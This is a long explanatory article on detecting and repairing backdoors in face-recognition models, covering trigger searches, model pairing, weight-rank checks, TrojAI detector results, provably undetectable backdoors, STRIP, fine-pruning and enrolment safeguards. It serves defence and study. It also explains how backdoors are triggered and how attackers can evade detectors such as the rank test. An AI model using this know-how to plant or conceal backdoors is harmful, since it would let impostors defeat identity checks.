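A bandana covers so much of the face that its mask may not be unusually small. But size cannot explain the failure with the tattoos, which are about as small as earrings. The method may fail because it looks for a single pattern in a fixed place, while a worn object moves and turns from one photograph to the next. These networks also recognised only ten people, and ten mask sizes give just a rough idea of what size is normal.

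Neural Cleanse must repeat its search for every person on the list, so a classifier trained on MS1MV2 requires 85,000 searches. A One-to-One backdoor is even harder to find because it works for only one impostor. The tester would have to try each possible impostor with each possible victim, which makes more than seven billion combinations.

An open-set extractor has no list of people, so a tester could instead look for a pattern that makes different people's embeddings match. But the FIBA mask described earlier does this even on clean extractors, so finding such a pattern would not prove there was a backdoor. For that, the pattern would have to be much smaller than any that works on clean extractors, and the tester would need several clean extractors for comparison.

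### Searching a library of accessories

Raj and colleagues narrow the search to things that people wear. They collected pictures of 50 sunglasses, hats, bow ties, false moustaches and masks in various colours, similar but not identical to the 50 triggers in their backdoored networks. The red sunglasses in their collection, for example, were a different design from the attacker's.

The method first computes a rough pattern *v* for a suspected target *t*, using 200 clean photographs:

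$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell\big(t,\ f(x+v)\big)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(v)+\lambda_2\,\|v\|_1\Big]$$

TV is the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Penalising it favours smooth areas with few edges, which look more like real objects. The method then moves each accessory across the pattern at several sizes and finds the position where its colours differ least from the pattern's. It pastes the accessory onto clean photographs in that position and counts how many photographs the network identifies as *t*. The accessory with the highest count is the most likely trigger.

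The guided search ranked an accessory of the right type and colour among its top five for 74% of the 50 networks. A brute-force search that pasted every accessory in many positions and sizes did so for 56%. Removing the total variation term, so that the first step was equivalent to Neural Cleanse, reduced the guided search's success rate to 66%. When the researchers added 101 types of unrelated object to the library, the guided search's advantage grew, with success rates of 68% for the guided search and 38% for brute force.

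Some backdoors required two accessories at once, such as a hat and a bow tie. The method identified the right pair in only 20% of these cases, and brute force never did. But the pairs the method found activated the backdoor on 89% of faces on average, so a tester does not need to find the attacker's exact trigger to learn whether a network is dangerous.

These identification rates apply only when the tester already knows that the network has a backdoor and who its target is. With an unknown network, the tester has to repeat the search for everyone on the list, which had 1,283 people in these experiments. The method flags a network if the best accessory makes it identify more than a set share of faces as any one person. Raj and colleagues tested 10 clean and 10 poisoned networks in each of ten trials and averaged the results. With the share set at 80%, the method flagged 94% of the poisoned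 networks but also half of the clean ones.

With a higher threshold, the test would raise fewer false alarms but miss more backdoors. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC or AUC) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUROC here was 0.817.

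One reason for the false alarms may be that 1,283 people and 50 accessories give a clean network 64,150 chances to exceed the threshold. Raj and colleagues believe the method is finding inadvertent backdoors in these networks. Finding these would be useful, because an impostor could exploit a clean network that mistakes most people in a red hat for Anna. But it would not be evidence that somebody had tampered with the model.

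The researchers added all the accessories with software, both when they trained the networks and when they tested them. The results therefore do not show how well the method would find a trigger that a network learned from photographs of people wearing the real object.

### How likely is a flagged model to have a backdoor?

The meaning of an alarm depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. Suppose one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the test has the error rates that Raj and colleagues found. Of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the test flags 94 of them. It also flags 49,950 of the 99,900 clean models. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is then

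$$\frac{94}{94+49{,}950}\approx 0.19\%$$

or about 1 in 530. The alarm has not even doubled the original probability of 1 in 1,000. A pass is more informative. Only 6 of the 49,956 models that pass have a backdoor, about 1 in 8,300, so passing reduces the risk to roughly an eighth.

For half of its alarms to be right, the test could flag at most about one in 1,000 clean models. Trials with ten clean networks are too small to show a rate that low. Even if the test had flagged none of the ten, its true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 26%, because a test with that rate would still pass all ten 5% of the time.

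A flagged model is more likely to have a backdoor if there was already reason to suspect it. If one in ten models from an account had a backdoor, a flagged model from that account would have a 17% chance of having one.

### Comparing two models

Unnervik and Marcel proposed a different test in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022). The test needs the suspect network's weights, the clean part of its training data and some clean networks for comparison. A company that has downloaded only a finished model is unlikely to have the training data, and may not know which other models are clean. The researchers' case study was face recognition, but they treated it as a closed-set task.

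*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* describes a later method that suits open-set extractors. Two extractors process the same photograph, and an alarm goes off if they disagree about whose face it is. Their embeddings are not directly comparable, because each model uses its 512 numbers in its own way. However, earlier research had found that a linear formula can approximately convert one face model's embeddings into another's:

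$$e'=We+c$$

The researchers found the matrix *W* and the vector *c* by giving about 13,000 unlabelled photographs to both models and adjusting the formula until the converted embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction as the second model's own. This took a few seconds on one consumer graphics card.

In the two-number example from the first section, the backdoored extractor turns Ben's face into (12, −5), but into (5, 12) when he wears the sunglasses. Suppose a second extractor lacks this backdoor and normally gives the same numbers in reverse order, so the conversion swaps them. Ben's ordinary embedding converts to (−5, 12), which matches the second extractor's output, so the cosine similarity is 1. When he puts on the sunglasses, the converted embedding is (12, 5), but the second extractor still returns (−5, 12). The cosine similarity is now 0, and the pair raises an alarm.

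The researchers tested the method on FaceNet extractors with One-to-One backdoors. They kept only networks that scored at least 80% each on overall accuracy, attack success, accuracy on normal photographs of the impostor, and accuracy on normal photographs of the victim. This left 23 networks with a large checkerboard trigger and six with a small square. They paired these with other FaceNet networks or with buffalo_s, a smaller relative of InsightFace's buffalo_l.

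The operator sets the threshold by choosing what percentage of ordinary photographs may raise a false alarm. The table shows the share of triggered photographs that the pairs missed at false alarm rates of 1% and 5%. The arrow shows which model's embeddings the formula converted.

| Pair | Checkerboard missed (1% false alarms) | Checkerboard missed (5%) | Small square missed (1%) | Small square missed (5%) |
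|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored FaceNet → clean FaceNet | 1.5% | 0.0% | 13.2% | 4.4% |
| Backdoored FaceNet → InsightFace | 49.3% | 12.8% | 32.4% | 6.6% |
| InsightFace → backdoored FaceNet | 36.6% | 1.9% | 33.2% | 4.9% |
| Backdoored FaceNet → another backdoored FaceNet | 31.2% | 2.0% | 12.2% | 3.6% |

The 5% false-alarm setting catches most attacks, but at a gate with 10,000 travellers a day it would stop about 500 innocent people, compared with 100 at the 1% setting. At a 0.1% setting, the pairs with InsightFace missed 76% to 91% of triggered photographs.

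Some of the alarms at the 5% setting were not due to a backdoor. When the researchers showed the same triggered photographs to pairs of clean models, 13% to 31% of the photographs raised an alarm at that setting, compared with 0% to 4% at the 1% setting. The pattern covers part of the face, which could make even clean models disagree. The triggered photographs also came from a different collection than those used to set the threshold.

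The researchers suspect that a better backdoor would be easier to detect, because some of their backdoors moved the impostor's embedding only part of the way to the victim's. If so, the method would be most useful against the most reliable attacks.

Le Roux and colleagues write that model pairing requires one model known to be clean, but the method's inventors report that it works even when both models have backdoors. The last row of the table supports the inventors if the two backdoors are different, because a trigger for one model then has no special effect on the other, so their outputs differ.

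A trusted model is still valuable. Without one, an alarm shows only that at least one of the two models has a backdoor, and the operator cannot tell which. A trusted model also rules out the case where both models have the same backdoor, so that they give the same false identity and raise no alarm.

The inventors consider this unlikely because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger and the same two people in both models. Shared training data could make it much easier, since extractors trained on different descendants of MS-Celeb-1M could learn the same backdoor from the same altered photographs. An operator should therefore choose two models with unrelated training data, although this may lower the detection rate. The two FaceNet networks, trained on the same data, worked better together than FaceNet and InsightFace did.

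Model pairing can reveal a backdoor only when somebody presents the trigger, so it cannot rule one out before the model is used. A developer could, however, run both models on photographs of people in common hats, glasses and scarves and look for unusual disagreement.

The method should also respond to backdoors without a trigger, although the experiments did not test any. If a hidden person's photograph originally lay 30° from the centre of their cluster, Zehavi and colleagues' projection rotates its embedding by 60°. The similarity between the two models would then fall from nearly 1 to about 0.5 whenever that person appeared.

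### Inspecting the last layer

Weight surgery also leaves a trace in the model file. An extractor's last layer is usually a matrix with one row for each of the 512 numbers in the embedding, and more columns than rows. After normal training, no row is an exact combination of the others, so the matrix has rank 512. Each projection removes one dimension, so hiding one person lowers the rank to 511 and hiding ten lowers it to 502.

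A developer can check this by computing the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the layer responds in each of 512 independent directions. Surgery targeting one person makes one singular value zero, apart from rounding errors. Zehavi and colleagues found that the surgery hardly changes the others.

The test needs no photographs, but its result is not conclusive. Some methods of compressing a model also lower the rank, so a low rank does not prove an attack. A model with full rank may still have a backdoor. Zehavi and colleagues show that an attacker who expects the test can avoid a low rank, and backdoors learned from poisoned photographs would not normally affect the rank.

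A developer who has the original public model can also subtract its last layer from the suspect one. If *x* is the direction that the attacker removed and *W* is the original matrix, the surgery changes *W* by

$$W'-W=-x\,x^{\top}W$$

This difference has a rank of one. Ordinary retraining would typically change the layer in many directions, so a rank-one difference would contradict an uploader's claim to have fine-tuned the model.

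### TrojAI and its 19,264 models

The largest trial of backdoor detection was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The programme aimed to develop software that could detect backdoors quickly and accurately before a model went into service. NIST provided reference datasets and ran a public competition. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, illustrates the competition with a traffic-sign classifier.

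*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the programme's final report. The testers trained 19,264 models for tasks ranging from image classification to malware detection and language, and put backdoors in about half of them. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran these on models that the teams had not seen. No round of testing was devoted to face recognition.

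One of two approaches, weight analysis, computes statistics for each layer, such as the average weight and the singular values, and trains a classifier on them to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. It is fast and needs no input images, but it needs example models to train on. One team's version reached an AUC of 0.99 on some small networks that detect malware, but only 0.75 on object detectors. Reese and colleagues explain that a backdoor in a large network can be spread over many small changes, which are harder to distinguish from normal variation.

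Trigger reconstruction took more computing but performed better on large models. It reached 0.93 in the same round of object detectors, and its best results in the five image classification rounds were between 0.86 and 0.93. The final report describes it as arguably the programme's most successful approach, but warns that it assumes a small, consistent trigger and can work poorly when the trigger resembles ordinary data, as sunglasses do.

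These scores come from a competition in which about half of the models had backdoors. A detector with an AUC of 0.93 might, for example, catch 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones. In the competition, 89% of its alarms would be correct, but if only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

How well a detector worked also depended heavily on whether it had been designed for the models being tested. In the image rounds, one team's detector did well on models from its own round but poorly on those from the previous two. In later tests, many detectors still worked when the network architecture changed, but they were very sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the type of trigger. A detector with a good published score may therefore perform much worse on a face extractor from an unknown source.

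Unreliable backdoors can be harder to find than reliable ones. In one round of tests on large language models, four detectors had perfect scores on models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst was no better than guessing. An earlier round with language models showed only a small loss, so unreliable triggers don't always make detection much harder. The possibility still matters for face recognition gates that allow repeated attempts, because an attacker can retry a trigger that sometimes fails.

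Detectors in TrojAI persistently raised false alarms on clean models, as they did for Raj and colleagues. Many of these models had learned accidental shortcuts from their training data that detectors flagged as backdoors. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

The testers found detection much easier when they had made the backdoored models by fine-tuning a known clean model, because a detector could then examine what had changed. A developer who wants a fine-tuned face extractor should therefore prefer one whose original version is available from a trusted source.

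### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors cannot catch every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no efficient test can detect some backdoors, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. An efficient test is one whose running time stays practical as the model gets larger.

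The first proof applies to any classifier, but only when the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that forgery is infeasible, and much of internet security depends on the same assumption. Someone who can read the network's structure and weights might still notice the added check.

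A second proof shows that a backdoor can be undetectable by any efficient test, even when testers have the model's weights and training data. It applies only to certain simple networks, which have a layer of randomly chosen numbers followed by a layer that training adjusts. The attacker plants the backdoor by choosing numbers for the first layer that look random. One version of this proof assumes that a problem from lattice cryptography is hard to solve.

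A modern face extractor has dozens of trained layers, so the second proof does not cover it. Neither proof implies that an ordinary backdoor learned from poisoned photographs is undetectable. The signature depends on exact digital values in the input, which a person in front of a camera cannot control, so the signature would be more useful against a service that accepts image files.

The first proof is most relevant to customers who can only send pictures to a supplier's server. They could never send enough test pictures to rule out such a backdoor. If the server returned embeddings, model pairing could still detect when somebody used the backdoor, because an independent extractor would not respond to the signature and its embedding would represent a different face.

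## What can be done at enrolment, in use, and to repair a suspect model?

An operator who cannot rule out a backdoor can still make it harder to exploit. Supervised enrolment should stop most All-to-One attacks, although nobody has measured how well it works. STRIP, a well-known check on incoming pictures, misses most triggers that people wear. Researchers have removed backdoors from small face classifiers, sometimes with a large loss of accuracy, but they have not shown that the same repairs work on open-set extractors.

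### At the enrolment desk

An All-to-One attack requires an accomplice to enrol with the trigger. If staff take the photograph and ask everyone to remove hats, glasses and scarves, the accomplice cannot enrol wearing sunglasses as the trigger. Staff would also notice anyone holding up a sticky note, or a printed pattern meant for a backdoored detector. Enrolment at home with a phone gives much less protection because the accomplice controls what the camera sees. Software is a poor substitute for staff, since the image-quality network that Le Roux and colleagues tried accepted most faces with a trigger.

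A rule against hats and glasses does not cover every trigger. Wenger and colleagues used face tattoos and white tape, which could pass for a plaster, and Sarkar and colleagues used smiles and arched eyebrows. Requiring a neutral expression would exclude the smiles, but make-up is harder to ban. Other attacks involve no unusual enrolment. The answers in the table are based on how each attack works, not on trials with enrolment staff.

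| Attack | Who enrols | Could staff notice? |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-One with glasses, a hat or a note | Accomplice with the object | Yes |
| All-to-One with make-up or an expression | Accomplice with the make-up or expression | Sometimes |
| Fake face reported by a backdoored detector | Accomplice with a printed pattern | Yes |
| FIBA mask on a clean extractor | Accomplice wearing the mask | Yes |
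| One-to-One | Victim, normally | No |
| Master Face | Victims, normally | No |
| Two people merged, or one person hidden | Those people, normally | No |
| Portrait accepted by a backdoored antispoofer | Victim, normally | No |

The gap for Master Face attacks matters least for now, because no such attack has worked well on an open-set extractor. The gap for attacks that merge or hide people is more serious.

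An All-to-One backdoor might also work without an accomplice if the poisoned images were labelled with a real user's name. Training moves triggered faces towards the same centre as that user's own photographs. If Anna were the target and later enrolled normally, a stranger with the trigger might match her. Le Roux and colleagues did not test this.

The operator could also compare each enrolment photograph with an older picture of the same person, such as the one in their passport. An All-to-One backdoor moves the accomplice's face into the region for triggered faces, so the enrolment photograph should no longer match the passport photograph. This check is untested. It does not require the operator to know the trigger, but it would fail if the passport photograph also contained the trigger.

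Le Roux and colleagues suggest searching for poisoned embeddings but leave the method to future work. A simple search for duplicates would find two accomplices who had enrolled with the same trigger, because their entries would match each other. A single accomplice is much harder to find, because their entry would be far from everyone else's, as a normal person's is. The operator could instead add common glasses and hats to a few hundred test faces and check whether many of them match the same entry. Reviewers could also check the access log for an entry that has matched visibly different people.

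Rules on accessories also help at the gate. Asking travellers to take off their glasses would stop a One-to-One attack that depends on glasses, even though the victim enrolled normally. Operators of street cameras cannot impose such a rule.

### Blending pictures with STRIP

STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues published in 2019, checks each picture as it arrives. It blends the picture with several random clean ones and runs the network on each blend. For an ordinary face, the predictions should vary from blend to blend. If the picture contains a strong trigger, the network should keep predicting the target identity.

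The method measures this variation as entropy. If the network gives person *k* the probability *p*ₙₖ for blend *n*, the average entropy over *N* blends is

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_k p_{nk}\log_2 p_{nk}$$

and an unusually low value raises an alarm. Suppose the network divides its answer for one blend equally among four people. The entropy of that blend is 2 bits. If the network is 99% sure that the blend shows Anna and gives Ben the remaining 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

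Wenger and colleagues tested STRIP on their worn triggers, with the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary pictures by mistake. It detected 41% of pictures with sunglasses, 39% with the bandana or white tape, 34% with dot stickers, 21% with the filled-in tattoo and 11% with the outline tattoo. These are averages across target people, and the rates varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points for sunglasses.

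The proposed explanation is that a digital trigger with bright pixels and a distinctive pattern stays visible after blending, while a real object fades into the other picture. When the object fades, the network's output varies as it would for a clean face. The results roughly fit this explanation, since the thin lines of the outline tattoo were the hardest to detect and the dark sunglasses the easiest.

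Facial expressions and photo filters used as triggers also mostly escaped detection. In tests by Sarkar and colleagues, STRIP did best on a slightly open mouth, which it detected in 30% of cases. They attribute the poor results to the triggers being large and changing from one face to the next.

Both studies used classifiers, which return a probability for each person on a list, but an open-set extractor returns no such probabilities. An operator could instead blend the traveller's picture with others and check whether the blended pictures keep matching the same gallery entry, but worn triggers would probably fade in the same way.

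### TrueBiometric

A newer approach uses vision-language models, which can answer written questions about a picture. *From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents TrueBiometric, a system that uses five commercial models to check a picture for patches, stickers, unnatural make-up, digital noise, and hats or glasses that look digitally inserted. If at least three models report something suspicious, the system flags the picture and tries to neutralise the trigger with calculated noise.

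The researchers tested 100 pictures from each of three datasets: PubFig, Labeled Faces in the Wild and CIFAR-10, which contains no faces. They used digital make-up and a patch-based clean-label attack. The vote found every poisoned picture, but it also flagged 5.6% of clean pictures from PubFig, 1.2% from Labeled Faces in the Wild and 2.2% from CIFAR-10.

Judging by the percentages, only 27 of the poisoned pictures showed faces, so even with no misses, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 90%. The models also varied widely. On PubFig, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 43 of the 90 clean pictures and missed three of the ten poisoned ones, while GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones might do better.

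TrueBiometric corrects a flagged picture *x* by changing its pixels in 200 small steps:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big[x_t-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x\ell(f(x_t),y)\big]$$

Here *f* is a classifier trained only on clean pictures, *y* is the correct name, and α is the step size. Each step makes the classifier more likely to output *y*, and Π keeps every pixel within a set distance of its original value. The classifier gave the correct name for all the corrected pictures.

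This 100% success rate is weak evidence that the trigger has gone. Searches of this kind can make a classifier give almost any chosen answer, and many adversarial examples are made this way. Given Ben's photograph and the name "Anna", the same procedure could probably make the classifier identify him as Anna. The permitted changes were also large. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, each pixel could change by up to 0.55 in PubFig pictures and 0.66 in Labeled Faces in the Wild pictures.

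The correction would be hard to use at a gate because it needs the traveller's true name, which the system is meant to determine. It also needs a classifier known to be clean, and an operator who had one could use it for recognition instead.

Detection is the more useful half of the defence, but Wahida and colleagues did not test it on people wearing real accessories, on open-set matching or against an attacker who adapts to it. Real sunglasses would not look digitally inserted, and even edited ones might not, since *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) uses generative models to fit an object naturally into a picture. Sending each traveller's face to several outside companies would also raise privacy problems and cause delays.

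### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning

If a developer suspects a model but wants to keep it, the simplest repair is to fine-tune it, which means training it a little longer on trusted clean images. This can fail if some neurons respond only to the trigger. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative, and for these neurons the sum is negative on every clean face. Small changes to their weights then don't affect the network's answers, so fine-tuning leaves those weights as they are.

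*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) removes neurons that are idle on clean images, then fine-tunes the model. The developer runs clean images through the network and records each neuron's average output in the last convolutional layer. The developer then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy falls below a chosen limit. Fine-tuning recovers some of the lost accuracy.

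"Fine-Pruning: Defending Against Backdooring Attacks on Deep Neural Networks" describes a repair that prunes a suspect network and then fine-tunes it. On a network that recognised 1,283 people and had a backdoor triggered by digitally added sunglasses, fine-pruning cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero, and accuracy stayed at 97.8%. Fine-tuning alone gave the same result, so the face experiment does not show that pruning helped. The benefit of pruning was clearer in speech recognition, where fine-tuning alone reduced the success rate from 77% to 44% and fine-pruning reduced it to 2%.

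Pruning without fine-tuning is risky. When the attacker had prepared for pruning, it reduced the face network's accuracy to below 23% before it disabled the backdoor. Fine-tuning still removed that backdoor.

Later results, both on general images, were less encouraging. In *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025), fine-pruning left attack success rates of 32% to 37% on CIFAR-10 and accuracy of 76% to 78%. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), pruning stopped a newer backdoor only after removing so many neurons that ordinary accuracy fell substantially.

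In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense*, Adithya, Samavedam and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise ten celebrities. One backdoor used real photographs of people in sunglasses, and others used a tattoo and masks added with Snapchat filters. Their own repair averages the network's internal activity for each person and finds the direction from that average to the target person's average. During fine-tuning, an extra loss term penalises the network for moving faces in that direction. The table gives attack success rates, with accuracy on ordinary faces in brackets. FT-SAM is an earlier variant of fine-tuning.

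| Trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 86% (93%) | 74% (98%) | 26% (89%) | 5% (72%) |
| Tattoo | 72% (78%) | 32% (92%) | 9% (92%) | 2% (87%) |
| Masks | 100% (69%) | 21% (73%) | 48% (76%) | 3% (63%) |

The new method almost eliminated the sunglasses backdoor, but the repaired network misidentified more than a quarter of ordinary faces, too many for an operator to use it at a gate. The original networks were also poor, since one recognised only 69% of faces from a list of ten people. Fine-tuning probably improved accuracy partly by finishing incomplete training.

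Adithya and colleagues suggest that older repair methods struggle when the trigger varies, as real sunglasses do. FT-SAM's results fit this, but plain fine-tuning worked better on the varied masks than on the single tattoo.

The new method also needs to know the backdoor's target. The proposed tool for finding it is Neural Cleanse, which rarely detected worn triggers in Wenger and colleagues' tests. Another version treats each person in turn as the target. It reduced the sunglasses trigger's success rate to 2%, but accuracy fell to 63%. It also needs at least one pass through the clean data per person, which would mean at least 85,000 passes for MS1MV2.

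### Repairing an open-set extractor

None of these repairs was tested on an open-set extractor. Voth and colleagues left countermeasures against their open-set backdoor to future work. Le Roux and colleagues later discussed two defences for extractors, model pairing and Early Identity Pruning, but neither repairs a finished model.

Pruning might leave the neurons that respond to sunglasses in place, because a large face collection contains many people in ordinary sunglasses and those neurons would be active on clean images. Fine-tuning on a few people could also damage the extractor's ability to tell strangers apart, a problem seen in Voth and colleagues' networks trained on 100 people or fewer.

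The developer could add correctly labelled pictures of many people wearing glasses, hats and scarves to the clean data. These would contradict a rule that places anyone in sunglasses near Anna's centre. However, the extractor might then learn a narrower rule that covers only the attacker's exact pair, as Wenger and colleagues' networks apparently did.

### When to replace the model

A repair is hard to verify. Researchers can measure how often the backdoor still works because they planted the trigger themselves, but a developer with a suspect model usually doesn't know the trigger. Good accuracy after fine-tuning shows only that the model still works on ordinary faces. If the developer has a specific reason to suspect a downloaded model, replacing it is therefore safer than repairing it.

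If the suspect file is an altered copy, the easiest replacement is the original model from a publisher the developer trusts. If the training data may be poisoned, the developer needs other data and should train from random weights. Liu and colleagues describe a middle course, adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase everything the network had learned, including the backdoor, and fine-tuning would then amount to training from scratch. They do not know how much noise would be enough.

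Repairing a model takes less computing time than training a new one. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their networks within minutes on powerful graphics processors, while training a large network from scratch could take days. But both repair and training from scratch need trusted images. Wenger and colleagues left fine-pruning out of their tests because the developer in their scenario had no such images. The developer of an extractor would need images of many people, with a history unconnected to the suspect data.

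Replacing the extractor also means rebuilding the gallery, because the new model's embeddings are not comparable with the old ones. An operator who kept the enrolment photographs can compute new embeddings from them; otherwise, everybody has to enrol again. Repairing a model by fine-tuning can also shift its embeddings, so it may require the same work.

### Requiring two models to agree

An operator who does not fully trust any single extractor can run two and open the gate only if both report a match. Each person is then enrolled in two galleries, so this method, unlike model pairing, needs no conversion between embeddings.

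The main cost is more false non-matches. Le Roux and colleagues' clean ResNet50 and IRSE50 extractors rejected 5.8% and 4.7% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of one in a thousand. If their errors were independent, the share of genuine pairs that at least one model rejected would be

$$1-(1-0.058)(1-0.047)\approx 10.2\%$$

If IRSE50 rejected only pairs that ResNet50 also rejected, the figure would stay at 5.8%. The true figure probably lies between the two, because a blurred picture or a turned head is difficult for both models. The operator could avoid some of these rejections by loosening both thresholds, since a stranger now has to fool two models.

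If only one of the two models has a backdoor, a small trigger should do little to help an impostor fool the other. Requiring both models to agree protects much less against patterns that also confuse clean extractors, such as the wave and the FIBA mask.

As with model pairing, shared training data could remove the protection. All five of Le Roux and colleagues' architectures learned the poison-label backdoor from the same dataset, so two such extractors would both accept the impostor, even if they came from different companies. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the chance that two models from unrelated sources both have one is about one in a million, and the two backdoors would also have to respond to the same trigger. If the models share training data, the chance could be close to one in 1,000. The operator therefore needs to know where each supplier's images came from, not just that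 the brand names or network designs differ.

The two extractors also need separate detectors. If a single backdoored detector passes the same printed square to both, each may correctly match it to the square the accomplice enrolled. In Le Roux and colleagues' tests with opaque patterns, a clean MobileFaceNet matched 98.8% of such pairs.

For a watch list, requiring two models to agree before raising an alarm would make a backdoor more dangerous. An attacker who wants to hide somebody would need to alter only one model, because the alarm would not be raised if either failed to report a match. The operator should instead send a case to a human reviewer when either model reports a match, although this would produce more false matches to check.
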